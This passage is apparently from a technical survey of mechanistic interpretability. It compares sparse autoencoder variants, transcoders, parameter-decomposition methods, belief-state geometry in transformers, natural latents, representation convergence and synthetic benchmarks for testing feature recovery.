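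TopK autoencoders keep the k strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. This makes sparsity easy to control, but a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, keeping an average of k latents per input. Suppose k is 2, and the latents' strengths are 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 on one input and 2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4 and 3 from the first and 2 from the second.

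Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption. Training requires them to rebuild every activation using only the first part of the dictionary, then using a larger part, and so on. In the rain example, if the first part contains only two entries, both must be active on the days with both features, so a later entry at 60° would add nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, this design cut a measure of absorption for words' first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the activations' variance. The protection depends on the researcher's assumption that features form a hierarchy, with general ones that belong in the early part of the dictionary.

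All of these designs score a dictionary by how well it rebuilds activations, but a large part of an activation may have little effect on the network's output. End-to-end autoencoders are instead trained to preserve that output when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary autoencoder used a group of 593 latents around a single direction whose removal barely changed the output. The end-to-end version, also trained to preserve later layers' activations, used two.

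Researchers have since trained dictionaries far larger than those of 2023, including one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 12 million of the Claude dictionary's latents ever became active. These totals don't show how many features the models have, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. The Google team that released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models made the same point, and noted that many of its latents probably overlap.

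### How latents get their names

Training produces latents that have numbers but no descriptions, and there can be millions of them, too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. A program finds the passages on which a latent is most active and marks the words where it responds. A language model uses these passages to write a short description, such as "mentions of rain". Researchers can then test the description on new passages with the guessing test that Korznikov and colleagues used for neurons.

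The label is a hypothesis, like the word "tree" on a node of a Bayesian network, and a good score supports it only for the kind of text tested. If the most active passages for the latent at 0° all describe rainy days, a language model will probably label it "rain", even though the latent is off whenever the sprinkler runs. Testing the label on new passages would reveal the mistake only if enough of them mentioned both rain and a running sprinkler.

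The procedure also describes only the text that activates a latent. Bricken and colleagues wanted a good decomposition to let researchers interpret how changing a latent's strength affects later layers as well, and they wanted the two interpretations to be consistent. A latent that is active on mentions of rain might make the word "umbrella" more likely or have almost no effect, and the label "mentions of rain" would be equally accurate in both cases.

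### The geometry behind each design

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each variant's encoder assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in activation space and can miss concepts arranged differently. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in that space, so these designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from the others. A TopK latent is active in a set of pyramid-shaped regions that spread out from a point, so TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles. Because k is fixed, TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

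Suppose a layer stores light, moderate and heavy rain at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU latent can be active only on heavy rain (values above 2.5) or only on light rain (values below 1.5). But any latent active on moderate rain must also be active on light or heavy rain. An autoencoder can still reconstruct all three accurately with a single "amount of rain" latent, so a low reconstruction error wouldn't show that a latent for moderate rain was missing.

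Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each latent has a location in activation space and its strength depends on how close the activation is to that location. SpaDE scores each latent by the negative squared distance between the activation and the latent's location. It then subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the strengths add up to 1.

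With locations at 1, 2 and 3, an activation of 2 gives scores of −1, 0 and −1. Subtracting −1 leaves strengths of 0, 1 and 0, so only the moderate latent is active. For an activation of 2.25, the strengths are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 reconstructs the activation. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

They tested ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders in four settings:

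- **Clusters in a plane.** The concepts were clusters of points, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. The score, F1, is 1 if a latent is active on every point of a concept and nowhere else. On a separable cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1, but on a cluster that no line could separate, they never exceeded 0.5. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.
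- **Clusters of different complexity.** Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought the error for a cluster below 20% of its variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for the more complicated clusters.
- **An artificial language.** They trained small transformers on sentences from a simple English-like grammar, then looked for parts of speech in the activations. SpaDE had a latent with a perfect score for each part of speech, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower.
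- **Photographs.** The activations came from DINOv2, an image model, on ten kinds of object. SpaDE had the most specific latents for every kind, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

The first two settings are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hindupur and colleagues built those clusters to violate the assumptions of the older designs. They also treated each cluster as a concept, while under the direction definition, light and heavy rain would be two strengths of one feature. The last two settings are better evidence because the activations weren't arranged by hand, though parts of speech and object categories are mutually exclusive, unlike many features of ordinary text. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best design. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and it may split one concept into overly specialized latents.

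*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly contrasts dictionaries that treat concepts as directions with dictionaries that treat them as points. Both can describe a curve, such as the one that represents character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A dictionary of points has entries along the curve, which show its shape directly. A dictionary of directions needs a group of entries whose combinations include the whole curve. Those combinations also include many activations that aren't on the curve, and someone still has to notice that the entries belong together.

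### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the next layer uses them. Tracing how a latent in one layer affects a latent in another is difficult because the layer in between is nonlinear, so the effect depends on everything else in the input.

A transcoder replaces that layer with an approximation. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Each latent therefore reads one direction before the layer and writes another after it. If an earlier latent has a strength of 2 and the match between the direction it writes and the direction a later latent reads is 0.6, it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later latent's total. The 0.6 comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text, so researchers can see which latents connect before they choose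 an input. The match describes only the direct path between the two latents and doesn't show whether the total will be high enough to activate the later one.

A transcoder may also work differently from the layer it replaces. In one study of how a language model adds numbers, each sum had its own latent, like an entry in a table. The layer itself might use a compact rule that a transcoder can only imitate with a long list of cases. Researchers who studied this example have proposed replacing the table entries with a small set of linear calculations, each used on some inputs, but they call this work preliminary.

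Cross-layer transcoders have latents that can write to several later layers, so they avoid learning the same feature again at every layer. Researchers use them to draw graphs of how a model arrives at an answer. On a given text, the graph reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because it includes error terms that correct the transcoders' mistakes. It also takes as fixed which earlier words the model's attention heads attended to, so it can't explain why they attended to those words.

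### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and autoencoders both add a new network whose parts must substitute for the original's. Parameter decomposition instead divides the original weights, partly because superposition makes connections between features hard to read. In the example with rain at 0° and the sprinkler at 120°, a unit that reads the rain direction receives −0.5 from the sprinkler. Someone who checked the weights along those two directions would find a connection, although it might be only interference.

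Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Suppose the layer's activation comes from two inputs, rain and the sprinkler, each 1 or 0. The weights form a grid with one row per neuron and one column per input:

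| | Rain | Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 |

We could split this grid into its two rows or its two columns. Both pairs meet the requirement of adding up to the original. But when only the sprinkler is on, we need just one column to produce the activation, or both rows. If rain and the sprinkler are each on 10% of the time, independently, the columns need 0.20 components per example on average and the rows need 0.29. The method would therefore choose the columns, which correspond to rain and the sprinkler.

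The program estimates how much each component affects the output on an input, adds up the k components with the largest effects, and trains the components so that this sum reproduces the network's original output. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks this way, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads its computation across layers. But every component has as many weights as the whole network, so a thousand components for a network with 67 million weights would take 67 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms the network uses on an input.

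The second version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), uses much smaller pieces. Each piece reads one direction from a single weight matrix's input and writes one direction to its output. A small network estimates each piece's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. The program multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the result to match the original output. If a piece is unimportant, any amount of it can remain without changing the answer. A penalty pushes the importance values toward zero. The method recovered the right mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and two harder ones, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey left open how to group small pieces into mechanisms that span several layers.

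*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the next version of the method, called VPD, to a language model instead of toy models. Removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces may miss the most damaging combinations, so VPD also searches for those combinations. For example, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not, so VPD would have to count both as important.

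The same requirement discourages the merging that affects sparse autoencoders. A merged piece could average the two inputs and write the result in the direction at 60°. When both inputs are on, it produces the whole activation by itself. When only rain is on, it still writes (0.25, 0.43), because nothing in the original network switches it off. An autoencoder's encoder would set the merged latent to zero in that case, but VPD has to allow for any amount of an unimportant piece remaining. The merged piece would therefore have to count as important whenever rain was on, and merging would no longer save anything.

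The results on the language model are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues report that between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active even when the number available varied eightfold across runs, while the number of active transcoder latents grew with dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed about 28 million of the four-layer model's 67 million weights into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 pieces were ever important, and the model used 205 of them on average for each chunk of text. Some pieces cover several attention heads, which is useful because transcoders leave attention out. Two of them work together to detect phrases such as "it is".

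But the requirement holds only in part. The damaging combinations found by a 20-step search changed the output moderately, while those found by a 320-step search left it with no resemblance to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, so it isn't clear how much resistance a correct decomposition should have. They also saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation was positive along the direction the piece read and the other when it was negative.

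VPD assumes that different inputs use different parts of the network. A commenter on the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* guessed that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every position in every text. Shi and colleagues mention doubt about whether mechanisms combine by simple addition of weights, as attribution-based decomposition assumes.

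The newest version tries to scale to larger models by using the weights and activations together. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train one set of latents, each of which helps rebuild an activation, as in a sparse autoencoder, and also switches one piece of a weight matrix on or off. The pieces that are on must reproduce the matrix's own output, so training doesn't depend on how they affect the network's final output.

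Cao and colleagues applied this to one weight matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They also applied it to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, using 442,368 pieces. In one layer of GPT-2 small, a piece that is active on mentions of NBC, ABC and Fox reads features for news organizations. It passes its signal to another piece, which writes to features for news in general.

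Researchers have compared methods using an intruder test similar to the one Chang and colleagues devised for topic models. A language model was given four passages that activated one feature and a fifth that activated a different feature, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
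| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

When Cao and colleagues trained VPD on one matrix per model, its pieces were hardly interpretable in the two larger models. This result may be specific to this setup, since Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed 24 matrices of a much smaller model together. On Qwen-3-8B, the transcoder did about as well as Cao and colleagues' new method. They treat a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition in which the same direction determines both when a piece is active and how much it contributes. Their method separates the two.

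Cao and colleagues gained scale, but they also dropped VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that any unimportant piece can stay in place, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without these requirements, a latent can switch off a merged piece on days with only rain. This removes VPD's obstacle to merging, so the problem with the direction at 60° can return.

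### Assumptions and blind spots

| Method | What must be assumed | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Someone has named the property and labeled examples, and a weighted sum of neurons can reveal it | Properties that nobody thought to name, and whether the network uses the ones it finds |
| ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder | Features are directions, few are active at once, and a flat boundary separates each one from the others | A concept that lies between others, such as moderate rain, as a single latent; separate entries for features that always occur together |
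| TopK autoencoder | Concepts lie at different angles and need equal numbers of latents | The full detail of a concept that varies in more than k dimensions |
| SpaDE | Activations that belong to one concept lie close together | Separate latents for concepts that distance doesn't separate |
| Transcoder | A few simple latents can imitate what a layer does | Why attention heads look where they do; a compact rule, if a table of cases imitates it well enough |
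| Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition, VPD | Mechanisms add up to the weights, and each input needs only a few of them | The boundaries between mechanisms that every input uses, or that are always used together |
| Cao and colleagues' method | Each piece of a weight matrix goes with one sparse activation feature | A mechanism that no single activation feature switches on; separate pieces for features that always occur together |

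## Can the structure of the data tell us which features to look for?

The extraction methods described so far start from a trained network and assume something about the form of its features, such as sparsity. Researchers can also start from the data. If they know how the data was generated, they may be able to work out what a good predictor has to keep track of, and then check whether the network does so. They work this out before looking inside the network, so what they find there can prove them wrong.

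### What an ideal predictor has to know

Suppose a machine repeats three steps, printing a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 depending on a coin flip. Someone who knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which step comes next. The step is a hidden state. A hidden Markov model is a system that moves between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and produces visible symbols as it goes.

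The observer starts by giving each step a probability of 1/3. If the machine prints a 1, it was either on the 1 step, which always prints a 1, or on the coin flip, which does so half the time. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin flip comes next and 1/3 that the 0 step does. If the machine then prints another 1, the observer knows that it came from the coin flip and that a 0 comes next.

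A belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. In this example, only seven lists can occur. We can draw each one as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next digit. An observer who has seen 01 knows that the coin flip comes next. One who has seen 10 thinks the 0 step and the 1 step are equally likely to come next. Both observers give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. But the first also knows that the digit after next will be a 0, and the second doesn't. A predictor that stored only the chances for the next digit would lose information it needs later.

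In general, an ideal observer updates the belief η after seeing a symbol x with the rule

η′ⱼ = (η₁T₁ⱼ + η₂T₂ⱼ + …) / P(x)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and produces x. Dividing by P(x), the overall probability of x, makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1.

### Looking for the beliefs in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether transformers track these beliefs. Their main example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state produces its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

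After an A, the ideal belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After AB, it is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences in a triangle gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without telling it anything about the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map, plus an offset, from the 64 numbers in the last layer's activation to the three probabilities in the ideal belief. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

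A linear map with 64 inputs is flexible, so they checked whether the fractal was an accident of the fitting. It was still there when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every activation to the center of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training.

In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief, so it can't show that the network represents more than its next prediction. The researchers therefore also used a process that repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer of the transformer contained all the beliefs in linear form, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between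 the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

The theory explains why a good predictor needs this information, but not why it should represent the information linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so linearity is a finding about trained networks.

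### How much of this comes from training?

Shuffling shows that activations contain information about beliefs, but not that the network learned to calculate them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The symbols revealed a lot about the state in one version, a moderate amount in another and very little in a third, and a linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 respectively.

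But it did almost as well on transformers with random weights. A simple record of the last four symbols did as well or better. This is probably because an untrained transformer still passes recent symbols through its layers, and the belief depends mostly on recent symbols.

Interventions gave better evidence. When the symbols were informative, replacing an activation with the average for a chosen state moved the network's prediction much closer to the correct one for that state. The error, given as KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ), fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.94. This effect shrank as the symbols became less informative.

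These results don't overturn the Mess3 experiment, because its error fell during training. But they show that belief experiments need untrained networks as a control, in addition to shuffled beliefs.

The trained networks may also be learning something slightly different from the ideal beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment, and the beliefs kept getting more accurate. In a single run ten times longer than that, the error eventually rose and then began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't calculate the ideal beliefs exactly, so it may learn an approximation. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes one, a restricted form of updating that attention can carry out.

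### Many hidden variables at once

Text depends on many things at once, such as the topic, the speaker's mood and the grammar of the current sentence. Ten separate processes with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, so a joint belief about all of them varies in 59,048 dimensions, while a separate belief about each process needs only two dimensions, or 20 in total.

Storing a separate belief about each variable is enough only if observations don't link the variables. In the pavement network, wet pavement links rain and the sprinkler, because rain would explain the water and so make the sprinkler less likely. Multiplying their separate chances given wet pavement gives a 30% chance of both, but the true figure is 14%. A network that stored only the two separate beliefs would lose this connection.

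In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running in parallel. Each visible symbol was one of 432 numbers that encoded the outputs of all five, and the network was not told how to separate them. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would vary in 10 in total. Capturing 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations took 11 dimensions, whereas a joint belief would need 135. The parts of the activations that tracked different processes were almost at right angles.

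They then replaced some symbols with random ones, which links the processes because an observer can't tell which symbols are noise. Keeping a separate belief about each process now loses information, but the networks still started with about ten dimensions. With a lot of noise, they later added more. This suggests that transformers tend to divide the world into parts even when doing so makes their predictions worse. But in these experiments each process's belief corresponded exactly to the probabilities of its next output, so the result shows how networks arrange their predictions, not whether they store anything more.

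The features in this theory also differ from those that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume. Each process has a two-dimensional feature that is active on nearly every input, because an observer always has some belief about the process. Shai and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some SAE latents are active most of the time.

### Beyond small networks

In these experiments, researchers trained the network on the process they were testing. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models 20,000-letter strings from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them before. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

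Linear maps from the activations recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the maps were more accurate than is possible using the true probabilities of the next letter. Over the last ten letters, Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activation that represented the belief to match a different belief. The model's output moved to the prediction that the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

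The models' layers contained more information about the process than their output reflected. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the paper, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks at only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also note that the interventions might work by changing only the part of the belief that determines the next letter, and that they chose the processes for their low randomness and distinctive shapes.

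Strings of three letters aren't much like English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each step. A hidden process with eight states in a ring set the direction. The process had a 95% chance of staying in the same state at each step, and otherwise moved to one of the two neighboring states. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch to predict this text.

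The ideal beliefs could be recovered from the smaller model with an R² of 0.49, much lower than in the toy experiments. The R² was 0.41 for a control model trained on text where the hidden state jumped to any of the other seven states, so knowledge of the ring explains only 0.08 of the 0.49.

Jerpelea also found that the average activations for the eight states formed a ring, but this could have come from information about the previous state, which was always a neighbor. In text from before the first change of state, the ring was no longer the main pattern, but a circle in the right order still explained 38% of the variation between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. This is modest evidence that the way a variable changes over time can shape its geometry. Prieto and colleagues' circle of months has a related explanation, since it came from which words appear together.

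All of this work depends on knowing the process that produced the data, and nobody knows that process for natural language. Even for a board game, the full belief would have more dimensions than a transformer's activations, so a network could store only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't determine what the network would leave out. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can also produce the same data, so the beliefs are well defined only once we choose a model, and Shai and colleagues choose the smallest. They don't claim that belief states are features, since one belief may involve several features and one feature may appear in several beliefs.

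### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take an approach that doesn't require knowing the whole process. They consider two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's variable is.

Suppose a greenhouse is warm or cool with equal probability, and contains 18 cheap thermometers. Each one shows whether it is warm or cool, and is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Alice divides them into two groups of nine, and her latent variable is whether the greenhouse is warm. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

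- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, the two groups are independent. If we already know that the greenhouse is warm, the first group's readings don't help us predict the second group's.
- **Redundancy:** each group is enough to determine the latent by itself. Nine thermometers almost always settle whether the greenhouse is warm.

We can measure how close the example comes to the second condition using entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the temperature before we read a thermometer. Reading one thermometer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and reading a group of nine leaves about 0.005.

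Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent satisfies mediation, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after learning Bob's is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med measures how far Bob's latent is from making the groups exactly independent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing either group. If ε_med is zero, the bound in the greenhouse is about 0.01 bits, so Bob's latent almost completely determines Alice's. With one thermometer in each group, the bound would be 0.94 bits out of 1, which is almost no guarantee. In a similar calculation for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell find that the bias determines the more common result in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

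The theorem works because Bob's latent has to contain everything the two groups have in common, including whether the greenhouse is warm. The converse is also true, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers satisfies redundancy. Bob could use the first group's readings as his latent, since once they are known, the first group provides no further information about the second. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if the first group determines it. The same argument applies to the second group.

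The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, divide the observations into the same parts, and have latents that account for the dependence between those parts. Many useful variables don't qualify as natural latents. In the example of the household that never recorded whether the pavement was wet, wetness explains the connection between the causes (the season, rain and sprinkler) and slipperiness, so it satisfies mediation. But the causes leave 0.30 bits of uncertainty about wetness, and slipperiness leaves 0.51. The resulting bound of 0.81 bits is weak, because the total uncertainty about wetness is only 0.94 bits. This fits the earlier finding that the hidden node could just as well be "soaked" or slipperiness itself.

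### From the theorem to neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that many kinds of mind may use the same concepts because those concepts are natural latents. A system with limited capacity has a reason to use a natural latent because it contains no more than is needed to connect the parts. So does a system that must handle missing inputs, because the latent can be found from any one part. They present these as intuitive arguments, and the theorem doesn't prove them.

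*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a forum post, had already criticized this wider claim in 2023. The proof itself shows one difficulty, since Bob's latent can be the raw readings of nine thermometers and the theorem still counts Alice's latent as a function of it. Similarly, a network that simply stored its input would satisfy the theorem without having a concept of temperature. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but finding it might require a complicated function, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a match means little when the function can be anything.

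Researchers would also have to choose how to divide the data into parts. In a greenhouse, two groups of thermometers are an obvious choice, but it is much less clear how to divide a novel so that the natural latents are the concepts we care about. The theorem is most useful for checking a proposed concept, because researchers can test both conditions on data without examining the network's internals.

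### Do separately trained networks become alike?

If many networks arrived at the same concepts, that would be evidence that the data determine the features. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable vision and language models tend to represent things in more similar ways.

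Neurons in different networks don't correspond to one another, so researchers can't compare activations neuron by neuron. Instead, they can calculate how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, then compare the resulting tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the tables agree, giving 1 if they match up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated.

Networks can score highly on similarity for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared design. Trained networks could still share concepts that random ones lack while scoring lower overall, so the result doesn't show that training makes networks learn different things.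 The paper also found that trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

Wide layers can also make the tables of two unrelated networks look alike, because random activations in a large enough space are all about equally far apart. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the original evidence on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the concern is that some of the reported alignment may come from random or spurious correlations, which become easier to find as the space grows.

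Some convergence seems to survive this criticism. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between inputs from the exact distances between them, and found that vision and language models still agreed on the relations after calibration, with larger models generally agreeing more. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results and that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging toward.

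*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the evidence is also compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This similarity would still help interpretability, because work on one network could guide work on another, but it wouldn't show that the shared structures are correct or that they are the ones people use.

Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't tell us which features to look for. If one network stored formality and cheerfulness in two separate neurons, and another stored a rotated mixture of the two, their CKA would be exactly 1, because rotation doesn't change how similar the representations of any two texts are.

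## How do the methods perform when the right features are known?

Agreement between networks can't show that a set of features is right, but researchers can test their methods on systems they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games, so Jonas and Kording could record or remove any of its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

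Engineers describe the chip as a machine that repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes numbers held in small stores called registers. Standard methods from neuroscience didn't lead to that description:

- **Removing one transistor at a time.** Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, which might suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". But transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none of them is specialized for a game.
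- **Matching activity to the output.** A few transistors switched on more often at particular levels of pixel brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection to brightness.
- **Averaging activity over regions.** The regions had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were a byproduct of the computation.
- **Using one region's past to predict another's future.** This method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the store for results of arithmetic. In one game it missed the effect in the other direction.
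- **Splitting all the activity into a sum of six patterns.** Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The matches were correct, but they explained little about how the chip processes information.

The last method is the closest to a sparse autoencoder, which also describes activity as a sum of learned patterns. Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from chips to brains, and they examined only the start of three games, so more varied behavior might have separated the parts better. On the other hand, the chip should have been easy to analyze because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment.

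### Activations with planted features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders in the same way by generating artificial activations. They choose a direction for each feature, decide at random which features are active on each example, and add up the active directions. They then train an autoencoder on the sums and compare its dictionary with the directions they chose.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions as features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (an angle of less than about 37 degrees).

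When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly, although all three explained around 67% of the activations' variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for every input leaves less room for other solutions. TopK's success also shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other designs failed.

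The test was still demanding because the layer had only 100 dimensions. By the theoretical formula in the section on identifiability, recovering the strengths takes a number of dimensions proportional to 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 101.

They then made some features more common than others, as features in language models seem to be. The most common were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. Training on reconstruction error would be expected to favor these features, because the most common feature contributes about 20,000 times as much to the total error as one of the rarest features at equal strength.

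These planted features were independent of each other, which is unrealistic. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made some of them tend to occur together. They also arranged 10,880 of them in hierarchies, so that, for example, "dog" could be active only when "animal" was, and never together with "bird". They recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

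They scored each latent as a detector of its closest planted feature. Precision is the fraction of a detector's detections that are correct, recall is the fraction of real cases it catches, and F1 combines the two. Matryoshka, the best design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a weighted sum of the activations can detect these features much more accurately than the autoencoders did.

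Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but rebuilt the activations poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left unexplained, rebuilt the activations well but had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse, because it could use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. This complicates the theoretical complaint that ordinary encoders are too simple, since a more powerful encoder can also get better at fitting the activations with the wrong latents.

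Making features occur together more often also raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1, probably because latents merged features, as the "rain and sprinkler" entry did in the section on extraction methods.

Matryoshka autoencoders came first in *SynthSAEBench* but recovered only about one of the 3,200 equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' test. *SynthSAEBench* included the hierarchy that this design relies on, which the other test left out. Benchmarks of this kind therefore partly measure whether a method and its test share an assumption.

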